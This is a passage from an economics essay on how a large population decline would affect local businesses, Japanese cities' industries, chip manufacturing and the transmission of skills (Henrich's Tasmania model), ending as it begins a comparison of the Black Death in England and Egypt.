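Firms rarely publish figures like these, so Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, inferred thresholds from the number of businesses in 202 small American towns, mostly in the West. If towns above a certain size usually have a dentist and smaller ones do not, that size is the dentist's threshold. They chose towns at least 20 miles from the nearest other town of 1,000 people or more, so that most residents would buy locally. Their model also accounted for people living nearby, recent growth or decline, incomes and land prices. The table gives approximate results.

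| Trade | Residents needed for the first | Residents needed for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 900 | 3,500 |
| Dentist | 700 | 2,500 |
| Druggist | 500 | 2,100 |
| Plumber | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Tyre dealer | 500 | 1,800 |

A town needs almost four times as many people to support two doctors as to support one. Bresnahan and Reiss think the main reason is competition. Two doctors cannot charge as much as one, so each needs more patients to cover the same costs. In *Entry*, a 2022 set of MIT lecture slides, Ellison takes the estimates to mean that profit per customer falls by 40 to 50 per cent when a second firm arrives, except in plumbing. Bresnahan and Reiss also found signs that later firms had higher fixed costs, which may explain part of the difference in town size.

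The table shows how many businesses would remain after a tenfold fall in population, given these thresholds. Before the fall, every town in it is large enough for at least two of each type.

| Town's population | Doctors | Dentists | Druggists | Plumbers | Tyre dealers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 falls to 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 10,000 falls to 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20,000 falls to 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
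| 30,000 falls to 3,000 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 |

Any town that starts with more than about 14,000 people keeps at least one business in each trade, but its residents lose choice and may pay more. In the winter of 1990 Bresnahan and Reiss telephoned tyre dealers and asked the price of a common size of tyre. The average quote was about $55 in towns with one dealer, $56 with two, $52 with five and $46 in and around San Jose, California. Tyres were therefore about 20 per cent more expensive in a one-dealer town than in a large city. But a second dealer made no measurable difference to prices, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that profit per customer almost halves when a second firm opens.

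Rarer trades would disappear from more places. Of the 202 towns, only 10 had no beautician, but 68 had no optometrist and 90 had no cinema.

These thresholds come from comparing towns at one moment, and a shrinking town may keep its businesses after its population falls below them. Bresnahan and Reiss (1987), in *Do Entry Conditions Vary across Markets?*, note that a town that has recently lost people may have more firms than its size would suggest, because the owners have already paid for things they cannot resell. Suppose 20,000 of the cinema's yearly cost is the cost of fitting out the building, spread over its life. An owner who has already paid for this only needs to cover the other 40,000, and will stay open until the town has fewer than 2,000 people. Between 2,000 and 3,000 residents, an existing cinema survives but nobody would open a new one. After an epidemic, many businesses could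 carry on like this for years. In a decline that takes 145 years, the cinema has to be refitted several times, so the threshold of 3,000 applies.

A town can also have a service without a business that specialises in it. Ellison wonders how to count a minister who does some plumbing, or a shop clerk who cuts hair on the side. These people resemble Smith's country carpenter. A town with too few people to support a plumber may well have someone like them who can mend a pipe.

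The estimates are too optimistic in one important respect if the whole country shrinks. A town of 900 people can have a doctor because medical schools elsewhere train doctors and factories elsewhere make the drugs. The 202 towns belonged to a country of about 240 million people, and the data don't show what their thresholds would be without the rest of that country.

### What Japan's cities have lost

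Japan offers a more direct test, because researchers can follow the same cities as they shrink. Ogawa and Mori divided the country into 448 urban areas, each a continuous cluster of densely populated land with at least 10,000 people, and used official censuses of business premises to see which industries each area had in 2009 and in 2021. The classification is detailed enough to separate supermarkets from convenience stores, and it contains 494 industries that can be compared between the two years. All of them still existed somewhere in Japan in 2021. So far, the contraction has been intensive for the country as a whole but extensive in many cities, which have lost some industries entirely.

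Industries in Japan are nested by city size, so a small city's industries are mostly ones that larger cities have too. For each industry, Ogawa and Mori checked how many of the more common industries were also present in the cities that had it. On average, 87 per cent were, compared with 73 per cent when they shuffled the industries among the cities at random. By their estimates, television production needs a city of more than a million people, lawyers and wedding halls need about 50,000, and bakeries and funeral services about 30,000.

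These thresholds are far above the American ones. One likely reason is that Japanese towns are close together. People in a small town can buy bread in the next one, so a town has to be fairly large to support its own bakery.

Many everyday trades also have low population thresholds that are close together, while those of specialised industries are far apart. Suppose four everyday trades need 12,000, 13,000, 14,000 and 15,000 residents. If a city of 15,500 loses a fifth of its people, it falls to 12,400 and loses three of the four trades. Now suppose three specialised industries need 800,000, 1.3 million and 2 million residents. A city of 1.55 million that loses a fifth of its people falls to 1.24 million and loses only one of the two industries it had.

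The censuses also show that the smallest urban areas lost about 21 per cent of their industries between 2009 and 2021, while the largest lost almost none. A city's rarest industries were the most likely to disappear. Ogawa and Mori ranked each city's industries by how many other cities had them, and found that 42 per cent of the rarest fifth disappeared, compared with 0.3 per cent of the most common fifth. Most losses seem to last, since 71 to 80 per cent of the industries that a city lost between two censuses were still missing at the next one.

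An industry with only one business in a city disappears from that city when the business closes. To test whether this explains why small cities lose more industries, Ogawa and Mori looked only at industries with a single business in the city. In cities below 30,000 people, 67 per cent of those in the rarest fifth disappeared, compared with 18 per cent of those in the most common fifth. In cities above a million, the figures were 65 and 11 per cent. Rarity therefore matters even where one closure is enough. But among rare industries with one business, the size of the city made almost no difference, so part of the reason small cities lose more industries must be that they have more industries of this kind.

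How losing an industry affects its workers depends on which industries remain in the city. A hospital worker can use some of the same skills in a clinic, but not in a sawmill. Ogawa and Mori call two industries related if they belong to the same broader group in the official classification. For each industry that a city lost, they checked whether any related industry was still there in 2021.

| Population of the urban area | Share of lost industries with no related industry left |
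|---|---|
| 10,000 to 30,000 | 26% |
| 30,000 to 100,000 | 20% |
| 100,000 to 300,000 | 9% |
| 300,000 to 1 million | 3% |
| Above 1 million | 1% |

Even in the smallest cities, a related industry remained about three times out of four. The industries that disappeared from the smallest urban areas made up about a fifth of all industries there, but they had employed 7.7 per cent of workers in 2009. New industries arrived, including guest houses, nursing care and solar power, and by 2021 they provided about two-thirds as many jobs as the lost ones had. The new jobs were seldom the same kind as the lost ones. The lost industries included hospitals, kindergartens and general stores, which residents miss even if few people worked there.

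These cities have lost 10 to 20 per cent of their people in a decade, so using their experience to predict the effects of a tenfold fall means extrapolating a long way. Comparing cities of different sizes gives a rough estimate. An urban area of 10,000 to 30,000 people has about 160 of the 494 industries. Ogawa and Mori's figures imply that, among cities below a million, a city with ten times as many people as another has about 150 more industries. On that basis, a city that shrank from 200,000 people to 20,000 would lose nearly half of its industries. This assumes that it would resemble today's cities of 20,000, which have larger cities around them.

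Ogawa and Mori estimate that a city needs about 30,000 residents to supply a full set of daily necessities, from obstetric care to supermarkets. In 2020, 198 of Japan's 431 urban areas were that large. Current projections put the number at 111 in 2100 and 48 in 2150. Ogawa and Mori argue that paying firms to employ people in a town below the threshold will not bring an industry back, because the town has too few customers. A government can still pay the fixed cost of a service, as many do for rural clinics, but the cost per resident rises as the town shrinks. Ogawa and Mori prefer to gather people in fewer places that are large enough, and to lower the thresholds with remote medicine and mobile shops.

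### Why young workers move to Tokyo

An industry that disappears from a small city usually survives in a larger one, and Tokyo has almost every industry. Between 2009 and 2021, total employment grew by 7 per cent in Tokyo and fell in every size group of cities with fewer than a million people.

Rarer industries also pay better. Ogawa and Mori's estimates imply that an industry found in ten urban areas pays about 13 per cent more than one found in 400, for workers of the same age, education and experience. When a rare industry leaves an area, workers who stay behind will therefore often earn less. They could return to their old line of work by moving to Tokyo.

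If young people move for this reason, those who lose most at home should gain most from moving. Ogawa and Mori compared the pay growth of workers who moved from rural prefectures to Tokyo with that of workers who stayed. Among those under 30, the relative gain from moving was higher for people from the smallest and fastest-shrinking prefectures, where often no related job remains. It was also higher for people from prefectures with the largest regional cities, which lose the best-paid industries. This second difference disappeared when they also counted moves to Osaka, Nagoya and Fukuoka, as expected if only Tokyo has the industries those regional cities lost.

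This evidence is more limited than the census figures because the sample contains only 95 young people who moved to Tokyo, from 35 prefectures. On average, their real wages fell slightly in the year of the move. Ogawa and Mori do not interpret that average, because their price index includes Tokyo's high prices but does not account for the variety of goods and services available there. They rely only on differences between the places people came from.

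The study does not show how much of the migration to Tokyo is due to lost industries, because the wage differences reflect everything that happens to a shrinking place, including the loss of amenities and a smaller local market. It also cannot fully separate the effects of population decline from those of earlier factory closures and the spread of fast railways and motorways. Small cities have been losing industries faster than large ones since the 1980s, long before Japan's population began to fall. At first, new industries more than made up for the lost jobs. Since the mid-1990s they have not, and small cities have begun to lose their more common industries as well as their rarest ones.

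Better transport can shrink small cities even when the national population is growing. Mori and Osawa (2021), in *Cities in a world of diminishing transport costs*, counted 503 Japanese cities in 1970 and 450 in 2015, although the national population grew by about a fifth. Over the same period, high-speed railways grew from 515 to 5,345 kilometres and motorways from 879 to 14,062. Faster travel lets a firm in a large city serve customers who once had to buy locally, so small towns can lose businesses even if they keep their people. Japan is therefore good evidence for the order in which cities lose industries, but weaker evidence for how many of those losses are due to population decline.

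### What if the largest city shrinks too?

Tokyo has kept growing while the rest of Japan shrinks, so industries and workers have always had a larger city to move to. This would probably end if the population fell tenfold. No modern country has gone through such a decline, so any answer is an extrapolation.

Ogawa and Mori's figures for Japanese cities above a million people imply that a city with a tenth of another's population, such as 3.7 million people compared with Greater Tokyo's 37 million, has about 53 fewer industries. That is roughly a tenth of the total, though the estimate is based on only ten cities. If the remaining 12 million Japanese all lived in one city, it would be a third of Tokyo's present size and might have about 25 fewer industries than Tokyo has now. This is conceivable, since Ogawa and Mori point out that in some economic models a small enough population supports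 only one city. Farms, fisheries and holiday towns elsewhere would then have no residents.

The estimate of 53 could be too high. Some industries may be missing from Nagoya only because Tokyo supplies it, and firms might open in Nagoya if Tokyo no longer could. By Ogawa and Mori's ranking, heart surgery clinics need a city of more than 10 million people, but Sweden has heart surgeons and fewer than 11 million people in total. The estimate could also be too low, because Nagoya's existing industries may depend on suppliers in Tokyo. Swedish surgeons similarly depend on scanners and heart valves from firms that sell worldwide. Nobody has measured which error is larger.

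Other industries would take over some of the work of the missing ones, as Stigler expected. A hospital without enough patients for a heart surgeon could employ a general surgeon who sometimes operates on hearts, probably with worse results. The main uncertainty in estimating the smallest population that could run a modern economy is how far such merging can go.

If Japan alone shrank, imports could fill many of these gaps. In a worldwide decline, even products sold worldwide could fall below their threshold. Suppose a disease affects one person in a million, a drug for it costs 1 billion to develop, and each patient brings in a profit of 200,000. A company would need 5,000 patients to recover the development cost, so the threshold is 5 billion people. It could profitably develop the drug in a world of 8 billion people, but in a world of 800 million it would earn only 160 million. A drug that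 already existed could stay on sale if keeping its production line open cost less than 160 million.

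## How many people does it take to keep modern industry and its skills going?

A world of 800 million people could have a modern economy without new drugs for very rare diseases, but hardly without steel, fertiliser, power stations or computers. The industries that make these need enough customers and enough people with the right skills. A few writers have guessed at the smallest population that could sustain these industries, and some anthropologists have studied whether small populations lose skills they once had.

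### Published guesses

In 2010 the British science-fiction writer Charles Stross estimated that it would take between 100 million and one billion people to maintain the technology of the time, without necessarily improving it. He was considering space colonies, which would have to make everything themselves.

Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* quotes Stross, who got the figure of a billion by adding up the populations of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones, which together ran almost all of modern industry. He left out most of China because more than half of its people still lived off farming.

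The 100 million figure comes from the number of specialities. In the post that Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* excerpts, Stross wrote that civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists. Even a speciality with only 500 people has to train about 20 new ones a year, or more if some drop out, and it needs people to teach them. Stross thinks products have become much harder to maintain than they look. The crew of an early nineteenth-century sailing ship could repair almost everything on board with the tools they carried, but no crew could do that for an airliner.

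Stross's minimum of 100 million people is a guess, because it depends mostly on the number of specialist niches, which he doesn't give. Suppose half of all people work, and a fifth of the workers can be spared for rare specialities while the rest farm, nurse, teach and drive. A population of 100 million then has 10 million specialists, enough to fill 20,000 niches with 500 people each. A population of 10 million could fill only 2,000.

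Training programs also need a minimum number of students. If a specialty shrinks along with the population, from 500 people to 50, it needs only two trainees a year, which is hardly enough for a university course. The remaining population could merge specialties, as a hospital does when its general surgeon also operates on hearts, or keep all 500 specialists, who would then make up ten times as large a share of the workforce.

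In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, the economist John Quiggin (2025) started from projections by Dean Spears in which the world's population falls to a billion around 2400. He compared this with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that had fewer than a billion people until 1980. In the second half of the twentieth century, its members bought some raw materials from poorer countries but made nearly everything else they needed. He therefore argued that a billion people would be more than enough, at least for an economy like theirs.

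Quiggin also did a calculation for the present-day United States, starting with a population of 400 million (it is closer to 340 million). He added 100 million people abroad who make what Americans import, and another 100 million who supply those workers. Together, these 600 million people produce their own food and manufactured goods, as well as most of the information technology the world relies on.

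The economist Tyler Cowen, who took up Stross's question on Marginal Revolution, guessed that if the world had only one billion people, mostly from today's richer countries, they would be about 15 per cent poorer. They would lose the raw materials and export markets that even very poor countries provide.

### How far can these guesses be trusted?

OECD countries in 1980 made cars, jet airliners, antibiotics and nuclear reactors, but not smartphones or most of today's medicines. Their history therefore shows only that a billion people can run the technology of 1980. Even so, a world that fell back to the living standards of France or Japan in 1980 would have lost a good deal but would not have collapsed.

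Quiggin's American figure of 600 million avoids this problem because it starts from the present, but it assumes constant returns to scale, which is what is in doubt. If a German firm sells a fifth of its machine tools to the United States, his method counts a fifth of the firm's workers. But if the other customers disappeared, a fifth of the workers could not run the factory, because its design office and largest machines cannot shrink to a fifth of their size.

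Small rich countries such as Denmark and Singapore, with about six million people each, import most of their modern technology, so their populations aren't evidence of how many people it takes to make it.

It also matters who is left. Cowen noted that if the world shrank with the same proportions of rich and poor, it would take far more than a billion people to maintain living standards. The OECD countries now have about 1.4 billion people. If every country shrank to a tenth of its population, they would have 140 million, not far above Stross's lower bound. But China and India would still have engineers too. Quiggin's estimate applies to a billion people who are healthy, well fed and well educated, and a slow decline through low birth rates would leave time to educate a larger share of people than today.

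None of these figures is precise, but 800 million is well above Stross's lower bound and only a little below the upper bounds. Modern industry would probably still be possible after a tenfold fall if the remaining people were well educated and traded freely with one another. A further tenfold fall, to 80 million, would put the world's population below all of these estimates.

### Advanced chips

The most advanced computer chips would be hard to keep making in a world with far fewer people, because very few firms can make them and each sells to the whole world. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. In 2025 its sales were about 120 billion dollars, including roughly 90 billion from its more advanced chips. It spends around 7 billion dollars a year on research, which is a fixed cost.

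Suppose the number of customers falls to a tenth and each buys as many advanced chips as before at the old price. Sales drop from 90 billion to 9 billion, and research takes up nearly 80 per cent of them. If all other costs shrink in proportion, the company has to raise its prices by 70 per cent to be as profitable as before. In general, if a share *f* of the cost is fixed,

new price ÷ old price = (1 − *f*) + 10*f* = 1 + 9*f*

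Research at TSMC is about 8 per cent of the sales in this example, but the firms that design the chips and those that build the machines also have large fixed costs, so the share for the whole chain is higher. The table applies the formula to chips of every kind, on which the world now spends about 100 dollars per person a year, out of an average income of about 14,000 dollars.

| Fixed share of cost | Price compared with today | Spending per person for the same chips | Share of average income |
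|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.7 times | $170 | 1.2% |
| 20% | 2.8 times | $280 | 2.0% |
| 30% | 3.7 times | $370 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 5.5 times | $550 | 3.9% |

People would buy fewer chips at these prices, which would raise the price further. Still, people with today's average income could afford even the price in the last row. Chips would be a larger expense, as they were a few decades ago, but a world of 800 million people could keep using them.

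Factories are more of an obstacle because they are hard to scale down. A plant for the latest chips costs 20 billion dollars or more. TSMC invested about 40 billion dollars in 2025, and a tenth of that would pay for one plant every five years. A new generation of chips has come out every two or three years, so the company would have to skip about every other generation or build small plants with higher costs. One or two plants might also supply the entire world, so a single earthquake could stop production.

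The machines that print the finest patterns on these chips come from one Dutch company, ASML, which sells about 50 of them a year for around 200 million dollars each. In a world with a tenth of the people, it would sell about five a year, for a billion dollars in all. Its research, on these and other machines, now costs more than four billion euros a year. Most of that research is meant to make the next machine better, so keeping chips at their present level is much cheaper than improving them.

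But the engineers who now assemble about one machine a week would assemble one every ten weeks. They would get less practice, and there would be fewer engineers to learn from. This could matter even if the company could afford to keep the production line open.

### Do small populations lose skills?

Farrell (2010), in *The Tasmania Effect*, linked Stross's question to research on how skills pass from one generation to the next, but warned that this research seemed to rest more on modelling than on evidence. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich developed the best-known model, in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), to explain how a society could lose useful skills even though its people were as intelligent as anyone else.

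In a simple model, *N* people make fishing nets, and a single number measures each person's skill. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker. Most fall short, typically by an amount *α*, because good net-making is hard to learn by watching. But people make different mistakes, and a few, by luck or experiment, end up better than the person they copied. The spread of the results is *β*.

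Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually skilled people. Its average lies *βε* above its most common value, where *ε* is a constant of about 0.577. The average learner therefore ends up with

new average skill = skill of the best person − *α* + *βε*

The best person is likely to be more skilled in a large group than in a small one, just as the tallest of a thousand people is likely to be taller than the tallest of ten. In a Gumbel distribution,

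skill of the best person = old average skill + *β* ln *N*

Combining the two equations gives Henrich's main result:

change in average skill = −*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having someone exceptional to copy, and it grows with the number of people. Skill stays constant when the two are equal, which happens at a critical population of

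*N*\* = e^(*α*/*β* − *ε*)

Below the critical population, the group gets worse at the skill with each generation. The critical population rises steeply with the ratio *α*/*β*, which measures how hard the skill is to pass on.

| Difficulty of the skill (*α*/*β*) | Learners needed to maintain it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 31 |
| 6 | 230 |
| 7 | 620 |
| 8 | 1,700 |
| 9 | 4,600 |

In Henrich's model, with *β* set to 1, a group of 4,000 people learning a skill with a difficulty of 8.5 raises its average skill by 0.4 per generation. If the group shrinks to 1,000, average skill falls by 1.0 per generation. For an easier skill, with a difficulty of 6, the same population decline only slows the improvement, from 2.9 to 1.5 per generation. People can therefore get worse at making nets or boats while getting better at making stone scrapers. Once the hard skill has deteriorated far enough, Henrich expects them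 to settle for something easier, such as a plain spear instead of a bow.

*N* is the number of people who can learn from one another, so it can be much larger than a village or much smaller than a country. If the model is right, the danger in a large decline is to small specialities, because a tenfold fall in *N* always lowers the hardest sustainable skill by the same amount, 2.3 on the scale in the table. If all 8 billion people belonged to one pool of learners, the hardest skill they could maintain would drop from 23.4 to 21.1, or by 10 per cent. In one of Stross's niches, which shrinks from 500 people to 50, it would drop from 6.8 to 4.5, or by 34 per cent.

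### Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when a land bridge joined it to Australia. Rising seas flooded the bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, leaving about 200 kilometres of water between them. About 4,000 people lived on the island when Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century. Henrich leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives about 1,000 learners for each skill.

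Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, barbed fishing spears, many kinds of net and sewn bark canoes. Some of the difference seems to be due to loss. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones vanished from the island's sites at around the same time. Stone tools became smaller and finer, as the model predicts for easier skills.

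Other researchers have suggested that Tasmanians dropped these things because they did not need them. Grease on the skin may protect better than clothing in a wet climate, and seals may be a better food than fish. Henrich answers that the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived on a similar but colder coast and had bows, fishing lines, seal nets, sewn capes and leggings. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they had contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland. Their food-getting tools tied with the Tasmanians' as the simplest in a comparison of 23 foraging peoples.

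Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute that anything complex was lost. They say that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, all of which are harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes "seaworthy", while Henrich considers them crude rafts.

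Henrich suggested that some of the bone tools were used to make warm clothing, so a simple tool and a harder skill may have disappeared together. He also accepted that the fish bones might have come from the stomachs of seals. In that case the islanders may never have fished, which would be odd for people on such a coast but would mean they hadn't lost the skill.

Tasmania fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because it is one island and the most important losses are disputed. After the flood, the islanders mainly had fewer people to learn from, since no tenfold fall in their own population is known. Any losses also took thousands of years.

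### Tests on islands and in other societies

One island can't establish a pattern, so *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared ten Pacific island societies as they were around the time of early European contact. All ten fished, and the ocean limited contact between them. Kline and Boyd counted each society's fishing tools and the working parts in each tool. In two examples given by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as sixteen.

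Larger island populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of fishing tools, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. The difference between them works out to about half as many kinds for each tenfold drop in population. That is a large effect, though Hawaii had only five or six times as many kinds with 250 times as many people.

The pattern also seems to hold among farming and herding societies elsewhere. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard and colleagues (2013) studied 40 of these societies and found that population accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in the total number of tool parts. The risk of food shortages made no significant difference. The evidence for hunter-gatherers is different. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population against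 at least one rival explanation. Only two, including Kline and Boyd's, supported a link with population, while four found that tools varied only with the riskiness of the environment. The idea is that people make better hunting tools where a failed hunt is more dangerous.

Read (2012) argues in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* that even the Pacific data do not support Henrich's model. Read and Andersson (2020) argue in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* that the model works only if the best individuals are implausibly skilled. They accept that technology can become more complex as populations grow, but they reject Henrich's explanation.

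Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the negative studies measured the wrong population. The model concerns the number of people who learn from one another, but these studies counted neighbouring groups separately even though they traded and intermarried. One data set treats nine groups of Shoshone, a people of the American West, as separate societies. This is like concluding that population is irrelevant because small American cities have the same kinds of tool as large ones. The head counts are also unreliable. For the North Foothills Yokuts of California, one source gives 360 people and two others give 3,900.

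This is a good defence against the negative results, but it makes the model harder to test, since anyone can explain a failure by saying that the groups were in contact. The Pacific islands are better evidence because the ocean makes such contact less plausible.

Vaesen and colleagues suggest that the link between population and tools may come from the division of labour rather than from copying the best person, which matters more for a modern economy. Larger societies usually have more specialists, such as full-time smiths, and specialists make more complicated things because they practise more. Specialisation even reduces the number of people who learn each skill, which in Henrich's model should make skills worse. Under either explanation, a smaller population would have fewer complicated tools. Better contact between distant people would help if copying is the reason, but specialists would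 still need enough customers if the division of labour is.

### Tests in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid the problem of contact by fixing the size of a group. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes a 2013 experiment in which the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and his team put 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. Each group saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, which earned more but was easier to get wrong. Over 15 rounds, the players chose what to make and could see how well the others in their group were doing.

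By the last round, some groups made only arrowheads. The skill of making nets had disappeared from them.

| Players in the group | Number of groups | Groups making only arrowheads | Share of groups | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 53% | 64% |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 42% | 41% |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 17% | 17% |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 8% | 3% |

The last column is calculated from an estimate in *Derex et al. reply* (2014) that a player alone would choose the arrowhead in the last round with a probability of 0.8. If players chose independently, the probability that all members of a group of *n* would make arrowheads would be 0.8ⁿ. The observed shares are close to these values.

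*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse than expected for their size. In their reply, Derex and colleagues found no sign of this. They also found no significant evidence that individuals in larger groups were more likely to make nets. Large groups kept the skill mainly because they had more members who might each keep it.

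A group can also lose a skill because, by chance, none of its members has it. This explanation is simpler than Henrich's, and it applies only to very small groups or very rare skills. If one person in five makes nets, a village of 50 will almost certainly have a net-maker. If one person in a thousand can repair a certain machine, a town of 10,000 will almost always have someone who can, but a town of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of having nobody.

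Henrich and colleagues list further experiments, with tasks such as tying knots, in which larger groups developed better skills. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2019 experiment with paper planes, had the opposite result. The planes flew further from one generation to the next when participants saw only one earlier person's planes, but not when they could study those of two or four people. Too many examples may have overloaded their memory. In any case, laboratory groups are tiny, work for an hour or so, and make things far simpler than a jet engine.

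### Is copying the best person realistic?

Much of the debate about the model is over its assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Vaesen and colleagues point to studies of small societies in which children learn mainly from their parents. If people learn only from a parent, or copy whatever most others do, the link between population and skill disappears.

Henrich had already considered a mixture. If people copy the best person a proportion *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, then

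change in average skill = *p* × [−*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)]

Skill changes more slowly, but the critical population is the same unless *p* is zero. Henrich and colleagues argue that *p* is rarely zero, because people usually learn first from their parents and later copy someone more skilled. Aka boys in central Africa, for example, learn from great elephant hunters.

A shrinking group may also respond in ways the model leaves out, such as practising more or accepting lower skill. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a group that catches 100 fish a day with nets, loses some members to disease and then catches 90. It has fewer people to feed, so it may well keep its nets. Henrich and colleagues object that some skills fail all at once. If people forget how to make bowstrings, for example, their bows are useless.

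A bakery with less skilled bakers sells worse bread, but a chip factory that gets one step in a thousand wrong may produce no working chips. However, the factory can measure the error and look up the correct step, which nobody in Henrich's model can do.

### What writing changes

In the model, each generation learns from the most skilled person alive. When skill declines, the next generation has a worse example to copy, so the losses add up. Writing, drawings and film let people learn instead from the most skilled person who ever lived.

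For the skill with a difficulty of 8.5, the best person in the group of 4,000 was 8.3 above the average. Suppose someone records exactly what that person did, the group then shrinks to 1,000, and everyone learns from the record as well as they would from a living teacher. The average learner ends up at 8.3 − 8.5 + 0.6, which is 0.4 above the old average, and every later generation reaches at least the same level. Without the record, skill would fall by 1.0 each generation.

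People usually learn less well from a book than from another person. If learning from the record raises *α* from 8.5 to 12, average skill falls to 3.1 below its old level and then stops falling. A record can therefore turn a continuing decline into a single loss, as long as it survives and people can still understand it.

Objects also store knowledge. Henrich and colleagues describe a weaving technique from Tonga that impressed Captain Cook's expedition and disappeared after European contact. Weavers have begun to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen, helped by their skill at other kinds of weaving. Someone who had never woven would have learned much less from the same cloth.

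Much of what skilled people know never gets written down, because they don't notice that they know it. In the 2000s the United States wanted to make more Fogbank, a code-named material for nuclear warheads that it had last produced in the 1980s. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who had worked on it had retired or left. Engineers needed years to make the material again. This was because production had stopped and nobody had kept in practice, not because the country was short of people. It had around 300 million at the time.

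In a large decline, more products would be in this position. A world that needs a new chip plant only every five years, or a new type of airliner every fifty, could lose most of the people who built the last one before it builds the next. It could place smaller orders more often, at a higher cost, so that a team always has work. It could also record far more of what skilled people do, and perhaps use AI to store and teach it. Digital records can't be read without working computers, so at least the instructions for making chips should also exist on paper.

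## Why did the Black Death make English workers richer and Egyptian workers poorer?

Plague reached Egypt in 1347 and England in 1348. Both were farming kingdoms with roughly the same number of people, and both eventually lost between a third and a half of them, perhaps more. English labourers' real wages then rose for about a century. In Egypt, wages rose at first but then fell back, and farm output fell by more than half. Because plague left land and tools intact, comparing the two countries shows the effects of population loss unusually clearly.

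### How many people died?

*The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, a review of the research by Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), reports that about 40 per cent of Europeans died between 1347 and 1352. They call this figure conservative, and other estimates go up to 60 per cent. They estimate that about 55 per cent of people died in England, 50 per cent in Italy, and 20 to 35 per cent in the Low Countries, central Europe and Portugal. Neighbouring towns could also differ widely. Trento lost 80 per cent of its people and Verona 45 per cent.

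The evidence behind these numbers is rough. The European average comes from 274 places, and *Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) explains how it arrived at a figure for each. For 177 places, historians have worked out a percentage from tax rolls, parish registers, wills and similar records. For 49 there is only a description, which the paper converts into a number, with "high" mortality becoming 50 per cent and "decimated" 80 per cent. The figures for the other 48 are based on deaths among the clergy or on the share of residents who had died or fled. The paper found no link between a city's death rate and its size, density or trade. This is useful because it means that the hardest-hit cities were not already different from the rest.

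*Plagues, Wages, and Economic Change in the Islamic Middle East, 700–1500* (Pamuk and Shatzmiller, 2014) cites estimates that a quarter to a third of Egypt's population died at first. Some 28 further outbreaks followed by 1517, and the total loss may have passed 40 per cent. The historian Stuart Borsch puts the loss at roughly half, according to Burke's review of *The Black Death in Egypt and England*.

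Egyptian officials counted some of the dead at the open-air prayer sites where families brought bodies before burial. Most of these counts are from Cairo. In *Plague Depopulation and Irrigation Decay in Medieval Egypt* (2014), Borsch estimated total deaths in smaller towns by scaling the rise and fall of daily deaths in Cairo to match each town's worst day. For the Delta town of Minuf in 1407, a peak of 140 deaths a day gave an estimate of 4,652, close to the 4,400 recorded at the time. Few other towns have figures to test the method against.

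### What should happen when half the workers die?

Imagine a village with ten good farms, each of which yields 100 bushels of grain a year, and plenty of poor land, where the same work yields 60. Of the twenty families who live there, ten rent the good farms and ten work the poor land rent-free. A landlord can charge up to 40 bushels for a good farm, because a family that pays this still keeps 60, as much as it would get on the poor land.

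Plague then kills eleven of the families. The other nine can all have good farms, and one farm is left empty. Its owner will take almost any rent rather than none, so the other landlords have to lower theirs too.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 20 | 9 |
| Total harvest, in bushels | 1,600 | 900 |
| Harvest per family | 80 | 100 |
| Rent of a good farm | 40 | Close to 0 |
| What each family keeps | 60 | Nearly 100 |

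Each family's wage, the part of the harvest it keeps, rises by about two-thirds, although the harvest per family rises by only a quarter. Half of the wage gain comes from working better land and half from the landlords.

Survivors gain this way only if a good farm still yields 100 bushels when most of the neighbours are dead, and if landlords compete for tenants. The gain is also limited. If the village shrinks again, from nine families to four, nobody moves to better land because everyone already has it. The survivors then gain more only if each family can use a second farm.

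Economic historians call this account Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population growth keeps people poor. Others put more weight on Adam Smith's point that fewer customers mean less specialisation, which would have made the survivors less productive. Both effects could have happened at once.

### England in the first decades

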